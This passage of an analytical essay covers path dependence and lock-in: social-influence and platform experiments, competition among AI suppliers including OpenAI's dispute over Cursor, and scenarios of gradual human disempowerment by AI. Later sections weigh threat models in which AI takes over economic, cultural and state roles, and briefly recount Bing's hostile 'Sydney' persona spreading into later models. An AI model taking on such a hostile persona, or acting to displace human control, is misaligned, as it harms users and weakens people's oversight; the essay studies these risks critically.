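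The songs did not have increasing returns to adoption in the usual sense, since a song sounds the same however many people have downloaded it. Downloading one song also didn't stop anybody from downloading another. Popularity worked by steering attention. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the data in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* and found that the download counts affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. At least half the participants listened to no more than one song, so whatever drew their attention first mattered a great deal. The utilities that took foreign reactor orders as a sign of quality relied on other people's choices in much the same way.

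An early lead can also be false. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) inverted the true popularity of the songs in a market with 12,207 participants, so that visitors saw the least popular songs as hits. According to the abstract, this weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity, and people downloaded fewer songs overall, though the abstract calls the results "partial and speculative". Of the experiments in this group, this one gives the best evidence that a misled market can serve its customers worse.

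Such errors may also fade. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how the better option can recover from a small minority if enough people ignore the crowd and pick what is best, because their choices give others a reason to do the same. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* reviews a field experiment by Muchnik and co-authors that found this kind of correction in only one direction. They gave a false first vote, either up or down, to some of more than 100,000 comments on a website like Reddit. Comments given an up-vote went on to attract more up-votes than untouched ones. Those given a down-vote drew more votes of both kinds and ended no worse off than untouched ones.

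### The better platform arrives late

Hossain and Morgan (2009), in *The Quest for QWERTY*, tested the other half of the theory, that a market can stay with a worse technology because it came first. Their participants chose between two platforms with different costs and payoffs. Heggedal and Helland (2014), who repeated the experiment in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, describe a game in which two buyers and two sellers each decide where to trade. Each participant does better on a platform with more people of the other type and fewer of their own.

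In one version, each player earned 9 points a round, after paying for access, if all four chose the better platform, and 7 if all four chose the worse one. A player alone on either platform earned 1. All four choosing the better platform and all four choosing the worse one are therefore both Nash equilibria, and the theory does not predict which will occur. Each market lasted 15 rounds. Only one platform was open for the first five, and in most markets it was the worse one.

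Hossain and Morgan ran 60 such markets. In every one, the players gathered on a single platform, and it was never the worse one. According to a 2010 summary from HKUST, the Hong Kong university where Hossain worked, a better platform that also cost more took longer to catch on, but it reached 90 per cent of the market after four rounds. When the better platform came first, a worse newcomer drew some players away for two rounds before they returned. Hossain and Morgan concluded that the danger of QWERTY-like outcomes lies "more in the minds of theorists than in the reality of the marketplace". The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009), thought the theory should probably be abandoned, except perhaps for languages, where switching is difficult.

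None of the 60 markets locked in to the worse platform, which is enough to show that this outcome is rare under these conditions. If it happened in one market in twenty, the chance of seeing no cases in 60 independent markets would be less than 5 per cent. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that, because the markets all drew on the same pool of 80 people.

Bozzo (2009) correctly objected that these conditions differed from Arthur's. In the laboratory, payoffs depended only on who was on the platform in that round, not on past adoptions, and every round had the same two players of each type instead of random arrivals. But Bozzo was wrong to describe the game as having only one equilibrium, since a player who is the only one to leave the worse platform drops from 7 points to 1. The players did have a coordination problem to solve, though a fairly easy one.

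A player who tried the better platform for one round lost at most 6 points. If the others followed, everyone gained 2 points a round, so the first player to move recovered the loss after three more rounds, and there were ten rounds to play. A buyer and a seller who moved together lost nothing, because a pair on the better platform also earned 7 points each. Anyone who regretted moving could go back in the next round.

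In *Competing Matchmakers*, Hossain, Minor and Morgan (2011) found the same pattern in a larger set of games. Markets tipped to the more efficient platform even where theory allowed the two to coexist. According to Kellogg Insight's *Why Markets Tip to One Platform (or Not)*, groups of four or eight players converged on one platform even when the two were identical. Identical payoffs cannot explain which platform won, so something in the history of the game must have decided it.

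### One changed payoff

Heggedal and Helland used Hossain and Morgan's own software and instructions with students in Norway, and again nearly everybody ended up on the better platform. They then changed only the payoff for being the lone seller on the worse platform with both buyers, or the lone buyer there with two sellers, raising it from 8 points after costs to 19.

The better platform lost most of its share, although in theory the large payoff should have changed nothing. The situation cannot last, because the other seller does better by following, and the payoff neither creates nor removes an equilibrium in which everybody gathers on one platform. The figures below are averages over the last markets each group played, when people had the most experience.

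| Platform open at the start | Better platform's share, original payoffs | Better platform's share, one payoff raised |
|---|---|---|
| The worse one, which cost more | 93.1% | 23.5% |
| The worse one, which cost less | 97.5% | 32.5% |
| The better one | 99.4% | 51.0% |

Each figure rests on only four or five markets, but the drop is large in every row. Hossain and colleagues had already found that the better platform stalled at 50 to 60 per cent in one game, where the worse platform was the safer choice for a player unsure what the others would do. Heggedal and Helland found that coordination failed whether or not the worse platform was the safer one, so caution cannot be the whole explanation. They favour the explanation that people repeat choices that have paid well before, and that occasional high payoffs kept drawing players back to the worse platform.

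Players were also about 10 percentage points less likely to choose the better platform if the worse one had opened first, although this effect was less certain with the original payoffs.

These results do not show lock-in. With the raised payoff, 27 per cent of players changed platform from one round to the next, compared with 4 per cent in the original game. The markets did not settle on the worse platform, and Heggedal and Helland say these were not QWERTY outcomes. They interpret the raised payoff as the high profit a firm can earn where it has no competitors. On that interpretation, the hope of having customers to themselves can keep firms from settling on any common platform, which differs from the failure David described, where a market settles on an inferior one.

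### Group size, information and the cost of switching

In a group of four, one person who switches shifts a quarter of the market, and the others can react in the next round. A single typist or farmer has no such influence. Escaping a bad position is therefore easier in these small groups than in most real markets.

Arthur's kind of lock-in is also hard to produce in a laboratory, because his random walk needs time to reach a barrier. *Competing Technologies* (2010) simulated his model with 10,000 adopters, and the market always locked in. With the network effect at half strength, the market often did not lock in. Halving the effect doubles the lead that a technology needs, which makes the average wait four times as long. An experiment with a few dozen people would therefore need a very strong network effect to produce lock-in.

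Much of the difference between the music market and the platform games probably comes from how much participants knew about their options. Hossain and Morgan's players could read from a table what each platform would pay them. Visitors to the music site had to listen to a song to find out whether they liked it, and most tried very few, so other people's choices influenced them more. Reactor buyers in the 1960s had even less information about their options.

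How hard it is to switch matters too. In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, Heggedal, Helland and Neset Joslin (2016) had people make an irreversible choice of platform without knowing how much the others valued it. Players readily followed someone who had already moved, but they were more reluctant to move first than the theory predicts. If choices are final, a better technology can fail because nobody is willing to adopt it first.

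Ciotti, Hornuf and Stenzhorn (2023), in *Lock in Effects in OLMs*, ran an experiment on online job platforms. Workers whose good ratings existed only on one platform would lose them by leaving. This kept them there, a form of lock-in to a supplier from which the platform could profit. When workers could take their ratings with them, switching became easier and highly rated workers earned more.

Finally, the result depends on returns to scale. *Do traders learn to select efficient market institutions?* found that when these were constant, two kinds of market both stayed in use, as Arthur's model predicts. The paper attributes this to sellers weighing the more efficient market, where profits were shrinking, against the other, where profits were higher but customers were leaving. Efficiency alone may not bring people into the same market if the gains go mainly to one side of the trade.

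### How much carries over to real technologies

The Norwegian students earned about 196 kroner for 75 minutes, slightly more than a research assistant's hourly wage. Larger sums would give people more reason to think carefully but would also make going first more frightening. Hossain and Morgan's players escaped the worse platform despite their short horizon. A player with ten rounds left has less to gain from moving to a better platform than a firm that expects to use it for thirty years.

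The bigger difference is that the players had no track to relay and no old skills to lose, and the platform they neglected was as good in round 15 as in round 1. In the pesticide cases, the alternative got worse while farmers ignored it. An experiment in which everyone can see both payoffs and switch for free leaves out most of what made those cases hard to reverse.

This is fairly good evidence that winners are unpredictable. Groups of similar people, starting from the same position, made different songs into hits, and the hits differed more when people could see one another's choices more clearly. The effect was strongest among songs of roughly similar merit. The results make it harder to argue that a product's success proves it was bound to succeed, but they don't support the idea that anything can win, and songs are very different from cars or reactors.

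The evidence for clearly inferior winners is much weaker. No platform experiment here produced a market that settled on an option everybody could see was worse. The closest result came from the music market with false popularity, where the experimenters introduced the error themselves. This gives some support to Liebowitz and Margolis.

Hossain and Morgan's experiment does not test the case in Arthur's second table, where the better technology pays less at first and improves only if people use it. Their better platform paid more from the start, as long as others joined too. To test Arthur's case, an experimenter would have to bring in people one at a time, in random order, let each technology improve with every adoption, and hide how fast the neglected one would have improved. Bozzo thought in 2009 that an experiment with accumulating returns and several possible outcomes would be easy to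 design, and that payoffs could be set to make it lock in quickly. None of the experiments above uses such a design.

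## Competition among AI models, chips and cloud providers

Makers of AI models can use today's customers to pay for and improve the next model, a feature that the platform experiments left out. Buyers also choose without knowing how good the neglected options might have become. If this feedback is strong enough, an early leader should pull away and keep its customers. So far, the leading models have changed often and buyers have moved a lot of spending between suppliers, although they switch chip makers and cloud providers much less readily.

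### Where increasing returns could come from

Drivers on Arthur's island gained directly from using the same side of the road as everybody else, but chatbot users don't gain in that way when a stranger picks the same chatbot. Any advantage of size therefore has to come through the supplier, most obviously through learning from use. A company with many users sees what people ask for and which answers they reject, and can train its next model on those records.

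However, much of this learning leaks to competitors. Through a method called distillation, developers can train a model on the answers of a better one without access to the better model's inner workings or original data. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), a commentary by the analyst Arnal Dayaratna, ranks distillation among the main competitive risks for AI suppliers.

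Lock-in takes longer when some of the gain from each new adopter also reaches the rival technology. In Puffert's numerical version of Arthur's model, the market locks in after 400 adopters on average. It would take 1,600 if half of every gain reached the rival, and it would never lock in if the whole gain did. With pesticides the opposite happened, because each farmer who sprayed made the alternative worse. AI companies try to keep their gains from reaching rivals, and OpenAI's terms forbid customers to train competing models on its outputs.

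Scale also lowers the cost per user. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites an estimate that the cost of training the most advanced models has multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016 and will pass $1 billion per model by 2027 if the trend continues. Spread over 10 million subscribers, $1 billion comes to $100 each, and over 100 million it comes to $10. In industries like this, which puzzled Marshall, the firm that grows first can undercut the rest. The rising cost also shuts out newcomers, since at that rate it grows about eightyfold in five years. But the leader has to pay again for each new model, whereas Stephenson's early track went on attracting connecting lines for decades.

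Lock-in to a chip maker comes mainly from software. Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large models, and since 2007 programmers have been able to write for its chips in its own system, CUDA. Code written directly in CUDA has to be adapted before it runs on another maker's chips. Engineers learn CUDA because employers own Nvidia chips, and employers buy Nvidia chips partly because engineers know CUDA, much as typists and offices once reinforced each other's choice of QWERTY. But most researchers now write in general frameworks such as PyTorch, which hide much of the difference between chips. Google trains its Gemini models on chips it designs itself, so a company can do without Nvidia if it is large enough to pay for the chips and the software, but a small company can't spread that expense over enough work.

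Cloud providers, which rent out computing and storage, charge customers for moving data out, and a customer that has built its systems around one provider's services must rebuild them to use another's. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which finished an investigation of the market in 2025, found that fewer than 1 per cent of customers changed provider in a year. Customers may simply be content, as Galbraith and Kay say of typists, but the authority also found technical and commercial barriers to leaving.

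The European Union has legislated against barriers to switching cloud providers. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026), since September 2025 cloud customers there have been able to leave on two months' notice and move their data and systems within 30 days. From January 2027, providers may not charge them for switching. Nobody has yet ruled on whether the law covers a company that rents access to an AI model.

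AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software, could also have tied customers to one supplier if each supplier had connected them to that software in its own way. Anthropic published an open standard for these connections, the Model Context Protocol, in 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the following year, before customers had built much that would need converting. A connection built to the standard can work with any of the three companies' models.

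### How much spending moves

The lead in AI model capability has changed hands repeatedly, which suggests that no early technical lead has been self-reinforcing. This is weaker evidence against customer lock-in, because customers may stay with a supplier whose model is no longer the best.

Spending figures show that many business customers don't stay with one AI company. Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* reports an analysis by OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. It covers some 120,000 companies that use Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools, and Anthropic's share of their spending on the two fell from three-quarters at the start of 2026 to about half in September. Among the 70,000 business customers of Ramp, a finance company, OpenAI overtook Anthropic in mid-September for the first time since December, but Anthropic regained a slim lead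 by the end of the week.

Buyers gave ordinary reasons for moving. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had outages in the spring when demand exceeded the company's computing capacity, and some customers disliked the restrictions on its powerful Fable 5 model. OpenAI offered cheaper models over the summer. Many companies also found that routine tasks didn't need the best model, and moved some of them to low-cost Chinese models that anyone can download and run. David Zhu, who runs the sales-software company Reevo, said he was moving work to OpenAI partly to save money and partly to depend less on any one supplier. He added that his preference could change again.

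Page thought that an early lead matters most when one choice excludes another. A company can use several models at once, so a supplier that wins one task doesn't shut its rivals out of the next. Among consumers, however, more than 80 per cent actively use only one chatbot and another 10 per cent use two, according to data from the analytics firm Apptopia in Big Technology's *The Key Anthropic Numbers You Need To Know Ahead Of Its IPO*. Even so, Claude's share of daily users across AI apps rose from 1.4 per cent in January 2026 to 14.9 per cent in September, while ChatGPT's fell from 41.8 to 30.7 per cent.

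A change in market share does not prove that customers switched suppliers, because the market is growing fast. VHS overtook Betamax mainly by winning new buyers, and something similar could be happening here. *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026) cites Financial Times figures that put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $47 billion in May and $65 billion in July. OpenAI's revenue also grew, by 35 per cent in part of a single quarter, so both companies were gaining customers or selling more to those they had. Apptopia did track existing users, and found that ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5 per cent less time in ChatGPT over the next month. They kept most of their use in ChatGPT, and people who download a rival app are probably more willing to switch than other users.

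The business data also come from the customers most likely to switch. Companies that buy through OpenRouter use a service designed to make models interchangeable, and Ramp's customers are mostly fast-growing technology firms. A hospital or a ministry that needs legal approval for each new supplier may switch far more slowly. The OpenRouter comparison also covers only two firms, which can compete hard for customers even in a market that few others can afford to enter.

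### What it costs to change models

Suppliers sometimes force customers to switch models. OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would retire several models, according to TecAdmin's guide for programmers, *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). Programs that still request a retired model after the shutdown date get an error. Most programs need only a new model name, but some need more work because the new models accept different settings, and one new model can use outside tools only through a newer interface. Customers who paid to adapt a retiring model to their own data lose the adapted version on the same day.

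Prices also change. Suppose a company sends a model a billion tokens a month (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) and receives 100 million in reply. If the company switched to the replacement OpenAI recommends, its monthly bill would change as follows at OpenAI's standard prices on 1 December 2026.

| Retiring model | Monthly bill | Recommended replacement | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
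| GPT-5 | $2,250 | GPT-6.2 Sol | $3,000 |
| GPT-5 mini | $450 | GPT-6.1 Terra | $1,500 |
| GPT-5 nano | $90 | GPT-6 Luna | $150 |
| o3 | $2,800 | GPT-6.2 Sol | $3,000 |

Every bill rises, though the replacements are also more capable. TecAdmin advises users of GPT-5 mini to try GPT-6 Luna first, which would cut this company's bill to $150 a month, $1,350 less than with Terra. The company would have to test Luna on its own work to find out whether it is good enough. If the testing takes $10,000 of engineers' time, the company would recover the money in a little over seven months, while a company a hundred times as large would recover it in two or three days. The $10,000 is only an illustration, but the cost of testing depends much more on how many different tasks a company has than on how many tokens it uses. Small customers are therefore more likely to take whatever their present supplier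 suggests.

Ramp's figures for July 2026, which Willison reproduces, show that customers are slow to change even between versions of the same supplier's model. Ten named versions accounted for 63 per cent of spending on Anthropic's models. About 19 percentage points of that went to versions that already had a newer counterpart, such as Sonnet 4.6 after the release of Sonnet 5. The spending data can't show whether customers stayed with an old version because it was cheaper or good enough, or because they hadn't yet tested the new one.

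Forced retirement also weakens lock-in to a supplier. When a supplier retires a model, everyone who uses it has to retest on the same schedule, and trying a competitor's model at that point adds little work. Railways never had a good moment to replace track and wagons together. OpenAI retired the August 2025 version of GPT-5 after 16 months, so its customers have had a chance to switch far more often than any railway manager did.

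### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a program for writing code in which developers can choose among several companies' models. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, had already absorbed his AI company xAI and the social network Twitter when it bought Cursor for $60 billion in August 2026. On 28 August OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) proposed a cut-off date of 12 November and said Cursor would get none of the company's future models, including the forthcoming Astra. OpenAI argued that it could not trust SpaceX to keep to its terms, since Twitter had broken a contract with it after Musk took over and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave it only a limited time to cancel after a change of owner.

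Dayaratna thought the worry about distillation was reasonable. Cursor handles a large volume of coding, debugging and review, so the answers passing through it would make valuable training data for Grok, xAI's model. Nobody had accused Cursor itself of misusing those answers.

Developers who used OpenAI's models in Cursor had several alternatives. Cursor already offered Claude, and Anthropic promised more computing capacity for Claude users there. The first Grok model that Cursor had released jointly with SpaceX's AI arm was available on every subscription plan. Cursor's head, Michael Truell, put OpenAI's models at about 5 per cent of its users' traffic, according to Digital Trends' *Stung by OpenAI pulling GPT models from Cursor?*. Developers could still use those models in Cursor by connecting their own OpenAI account, though Cursor would no longer handle the billing or pick a model for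 them. They could also move to Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool.

In the end they didn't need any of these. On 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new cutoff date, as Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* recounts. SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November, and two days later the companies announced a new agreement. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the tool kept OpenAI's models, gained Astra, and became subject to stronger protections on how it uses them. Neither company disclosed the terms. Because developers kept their access, the case cannot show how many would have changed models, changed tools or put up with the loss.

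Truell's figure is the best evidence of what was at stake. If it is right, few of Cursor's users depended on OpenAI, but he had good reason to play down the damage. According to Dayaratna, Grok 4.6 was also gaining users in Cursor within weeks of its release, which suggests that many Cursor users readily try new models.

OpenAI did not explain why it changed its mind. Clubic relays TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI may not have wanted to abandon a popular tool while raising its revenue ahead of a stock-market listing, and that SpaceX may have wanted to protect a $60 billion purchase or sign OpenAI up as a data-centre customer. Anthropic reportedly pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing. If so, SpaceX competes with Anthropic through Grok, distributes Claude through Cursor, and rents Anthropic the machines. Dayaratna suspected that this was why Anthropic kept supplying Cursor, although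 it had restricted another coding tool, Windsurf, after OpenAI moved to buy it.

OpenAI took three months to reverse a refusal much like the one Sony gave Hitachi over the Betamax. OpenAI's customers could see immediately which competitors would get their business, so it was probably easier for OpenAI to judge what it would lose by refusing than it was for Sony in 1975.

Supplier lock-in usually means that the customer can't leave, but in this case the supplier was leaving. The Next Web points out that Europe's switching rules don't cover this, and that developers had 75 days' notice under a contract they had never seen. They were not locked in to OpenAI, but three companies were still negotiating which models the developers could use and on what terms.

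Competition may become less open if suppliers tie models more closely to their own tools, because a customer who wanted a better model would also have to give up a familiar tool. Dayaratna expects advantages for companies that design the model together with the software that plans the task, selects the relevant files and checks the results. OpenAI does this with Codex, Anthropic with Claude Code and SpaceX with Grok. His forecast is reasonable, but he made it in September, when he also expected OpenAI's models to leave Cursor's standard menu. He saw no decisive leader among these combinations of model and software.

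### Whether one kind of model is locked in

Suppliers can keep overtaking one another while all selling much the same design. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at Google, named this possibility in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*. A research idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available software and hardware, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Hooker's main example is the neural network. Researchers had worked out most of the important ideas by the end of the 1980s, but computers then were bad at the huge numbers of simple parallel calculations that large networks need. Graphics chips, which were designed for video games, were good at them. Hooker compares a 2012 project that used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to teach a network to recognise cats with one a year later that did the same job with two ordinary processors and four graphics chips.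 AI was then developed on a design meant for games, much as nuclear power stations were developed from a reactor meant for submarines.

Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in 2017. They presented its ability to do many calculations in parallel as one of its main advantages over the networks it replaced. Chip makers have since improved their products for the calculations that transformers need, and each improvement lowers the cost of training transformers relative to untried designs.

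Training, peer review and funding can reinforce lock-in. Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, argues that science tends to settle on methods that no small change would improve, even where a fundamentally different method would be better. Students spend years learning the established approach, reviewers trained in it judge new work, and funders prefer proposals with early results. All of this could apply to AI research. But Mabrok cannot show that the better methods exist, the same difficulty Liebowitz and Margolis raised about neglected technologies. One of his own examples also counts against his argument, since British scientists long resisted a German theory of how wings produce lift but eventually adopted it because it worked.

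The evidence for lock-in to graphics chips is better than the evidence for lock-in to the transformer. In 2025 Nvidia released Nemotron-H, a family of models that replaced most of the transformer's characteristic attention layers with layers from a competing design, Mamba. So companies, including the largest chip maker, do try alternatives to the transformer. But Mamba's inventors had designed it specifically to run efficiently on graphics chips. An alternative that needed a different sort of chip would have had a much harder time, as Hooker's argument predicts.

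It is harder to say whether a different start would have led elsewhere. Someone who shares Page's view of the petrol engine could reply that simple parallel calculation uses silicon efficiently, so chips like these would have won without video games. AI companies also have an advantage over the utilities in Cowan's account of reactors, since they can test a new design on a small model for very little money. But a design that works well in a small model may do badly in a large one, and only an expensive training run can settle the question. As training costs rise, each of these tests becomes a bigger financial risk.

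Schön and colleagues cite a McKinsey estimate that the world's data centres will need between 171 and 219 gigawatts by 2030, compared with about 60 in 2023, and that AI will account for around 70 per cent of this. Investment in data centres gives their owners a strong reason to prefer kinds of AI that need a great deal of computing, though it does not commit them to one supplier, because they can rent the centres to any AI company.

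### Changing suppliers and stopping altogether

The developers who used OpenAI's models in Cursor could have switched to Claude, Grok, Codex, or OpenAI directly, each of which is another AI model or another way to reach the same one. The guide to replacing GPT-5 likewise lists only other models. The ease of switching therefore measures only how well one model substitutes for another, not how well a person or older software would substitute for all of them. Similarly, cotton growers could still change insecticides long after many of them had lost the means to farm without spraying.

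Competition among suppliers can even increase reliance on AI, because a price war makes it cheaper to hand over the next task. Competition limits what any one supplier can charge or demand, but customers' need for AI stays the same or grows. It is therefore not the restraining feedback that Jedlička finds missing from the gradual scenarios. A company that feared losing its only supplier might keep a few people who could do the work by hand, but it would have less reason to pay them if it were confident that another supplier would always step in.

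## Delegating work and decisions to AI

A company that lets go of the people who could do its work without AI saves money, and it risks little as long as some AI supplier can do the job. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) considers what would happen if most companies, governments and audiences did the same. It argues that institutions serve people largely because they depend on people. Economies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to believe them. People also steer these systems by voting or choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think the dependence matters more. They also think its importance is hard to appreciate because no society has ever been without it.

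The loss of human influence over society to AI has been called gradual disempowerment. It requires AI that can replace people in almost every role, but not a sudden jump in ability or AI that seeks power.

### The economy, culture and the state

Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. Firms therefore have to care what ordinary people want and what they will put up with at work. If AI systems did most of the work, the money that now goes to labour would go to the systems' owners. Unless governments redistributed it, households would lose their influence over firms as customers as well as workers.

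Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to start this process, because a firm that insisted on human oversight would be slower and more expensive than one that didn't. The process then reinforces itself through what they call anticipatory disinvestment. For example, if enough people expect translation jobs to disappear by the time they finish four years of training, fewer will train, translators will become scarce, and firms that might have waited will buy AI translation. People's expectations thus help to bring about the outcome they expect, as Arthur thought would happen with beliefs about which standard would win.

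In a model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise during the first stage of automation, then collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, workers would be doing well for much of the time they still had the bargaining power to object.

The change would become hard to reverse once people earned too little to outbid AI-run firms for land, energy and raw materials. Possible checks include taxes on AI revenue, laws that require human oversight, and wider ownership of capital. Kulveit and colleagues doubt wider ownership would be enough, citing Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution rich and still lost power to new entrepreneurs. They expect laws that limit AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more profit a law costs firms, the more reason they have to evade it.

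The argument about culture starts from the premise that a belief that ruins the community holding it tends to disappear with that community, which limits the harm an idea can do. AI systems that write, recommend and pass on ideas could remove this limit, because an idea could then spread without many people believing it. The positive feedback is a network effect, in which people who avoid AI miss more of what everyone else is doing as more conversation and entertainment passes through it. The change would be hardest to undo if AI systems kept producing culture for one another after people could no longer follow it.

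One example of a machine-spread idea is "Sydney", an unstable and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. But the companies noticed and usually adjust their products to suppress it, so this small case also shows a working check on the spread of such behaviour.

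*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the spiral starts in culture, where people form the values they later use to govern the economy and the state. It claims that recommendation algorithms have already shifted elections and eroded trust in institutions, but it supports this with a 2014 book chapter, which is too early to have measured most of those effects. The order of events is therefore still a guess.

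The argument about the state is stronger because it has something like a precedent. Governments that live on oil revenue, known as rentier states, depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to answer to them less. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might also become less accountable. If it automated its police and army too, it would no longer need the consent of police and soldiers, who can now refuse orders. Each step makes it easier to ignore citizens and leaves them with less power to prevent the next. Their loss of power would be very hard to reverse once the security services could predict and stop protests, since revolt has always been the last resort.

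*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI companies by the token, uses the same comparison but overstates it. It says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which isn't true of the last two. Oil seems to affect accountability more reliably than it affects income, and even that effect depends on the order of events. Norway was already a democracy with a working tax system when it found oil in 1969, and it is still a democracy. This hopeful case of path dependence supports the paper's advice to pass such a tax early, while governments still need their voters.

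However, a government funded by a token tax depends on the revenue of AI companies, the same condition that was expected to weaken democracy. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden". If the state protects people from losing their income, they come to depend on the state, and if it regulates AI's influence on culture, it gains power over what citizens hear.

People might notice that they are losing control of AI and try to stop it, but companies that profit from AI can spend money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, so protections may weaken while people still rely on them. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that governments respond to visible crises, such as by rushing relief to a collapsing industry, while the slow decline in people's economic role never becomes urgent enough to deal with.

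### Collapse and dependence

The other scenario that Jedlička criticises, from Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), is also gradual but ends differently. Many smaller harms from AI could weaken societies until one more shock causes a collapse from which they can't recover. In her illustration, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and nobody can tell real news from fake. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars because governments can no longer cooperate.

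Kasirzadeh's societies fail because they have no resilience left, whereas in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario the economy may be booming when people lose control of it. Her account depends less on lock-in, because her societies could fail without having forgotten how to work without AI, although a blackout would be worse if they had. Its weak point is the claim that nobody recovers. She defends this by arguing that the modern world is far more connected than past civilisations that collapsed, and points to how quickly Covid-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but most countries recovered from it.

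*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which is mainly about military rivalry, gives the account closest to lock-in. It describes firms that first use AI for emails and office tasks, then for whole projects, departments and supply chains. Work speeds up until only more AI can keep pace with it. People lose the skills they would need to take over again, and switching off the systems becomes as unthinkable as switching off the power grid. Armed forces go through the same process because a force without AI would lose to one with it.

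Relying on a technology does not by itself mean losing control. Societies depend on the power grid, but people still decide what to do with the electricity. With AI, people would also hand over the decisions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives a useful test for when this becomes permanent. Delegation is not yet disempowerment if people keep effective rights to decide, have something to replace the AI with, and have institutions able to revise the arrangement.

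The process might also begin before AI can work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. If the humans on those teams mostly defer to the AI, and the teams still win because they are faster, then much of the work that matters could drift away from what people value even while every job still has a person in it.

Hendrycks and his co-authors are less convincing on remedies for this slow process. Their main proposal is deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to gain dominance through AI. That might prevent a sudden grab for power, but it would not address reliance on AI in office work or supply chains. They also urge states to adopt AI in the army and the economy to stay competitive, which would speed up the dependence they warn about. They do propose legal limits on what AI agents may do,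 whose effect would depend heavily on how strict they were.

### Jedlička's case for branching paths

Jedlička accuses Kulveit and Kasirzadeh of determinism and also describes how he thinks societies would respond. He borrows a metaphor from Alex Roland, a historian of military technology, who wrote that an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. People respond to what they believe a technology means, and they often push back when they feel it threatens a freedom they value. The workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than the textile workers of 1811 did.

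Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on AI companies, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence. The outcome could differ between the United States, China and the European Union, whose institutions already treat AI differently. He therefore expects societies to diverge, whereas the gradual scenarios have the whole world moving in the same direction. He also thinks the turning point might come before any technical breakthrough, because if enough people expect AI to surpass human abilities, they may act on that expectation and change what happens. He calls this a "social singularity".

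His charge that the scenarios contain only positive feedback is partly wrong. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts, elections, regulation and revolution, all of which are forms of negative feedback. They argue that AI would weaken each of these, though they could be wrong. Kasirzadeh draws her path to collapse as a zigzag to allow for local recoveries, and she says it is an open question how to identify the point beyond which negative feedback can no longer contain a crisis.

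Kasirzadeh's scenario, at least, also includes conflict, such as riots and wars. In one example, citizens resist surveillance, the government responds with more of it, and democratic institutions weaken. A fairer criticism is that resistance never succeeds in these scenarios, and Jedlička is right that its failure needs an argument. Kulveit and colleagues give one for the late stage, when the state no longer needs its people, but their argument is much weaker for the earlier years, when unions, voters and juries keep most of their present power.

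Not all of Jedlička's own mechanisms favour resistance. The loyalist bloc is a positive feedback, because each new job that depends on AI adds someone with a reason to defend it. Nicaragua's cotton growers behaved like such a bloc when they got a ban on a poisonous insecticide lifted within the year. Jedlička also notes that the Luddites' direct impact was often short-lived, and he allows that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before sudden unrest interrupted them. The dispute is largely about timing, because Kulveit and colleagues would say the unrest came too late if armies and tax systems no longer needed people by then.

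### If people can see it coming

Liebowitz and Margolis's case against lock-in offers only limited reassurance about AI. They denied only that markets stay in third-degree errors, the kind that can be remedied. A society could still lose control of AI through a second-degree error, by taking a path that later proved worse but was too expensive to leave. Economists looking back could find that every firm had chosen reasonably given what it knew, and report no market failure.

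But the second-degree defence requires that nobody could have known about the danger, and several groups of researchers have now published warnings. Anyone who believes them faces Liebowitz and Margolis's question again. If the danger is real and avoiding it costs less than the harm, why does nobody pay to avoid it?

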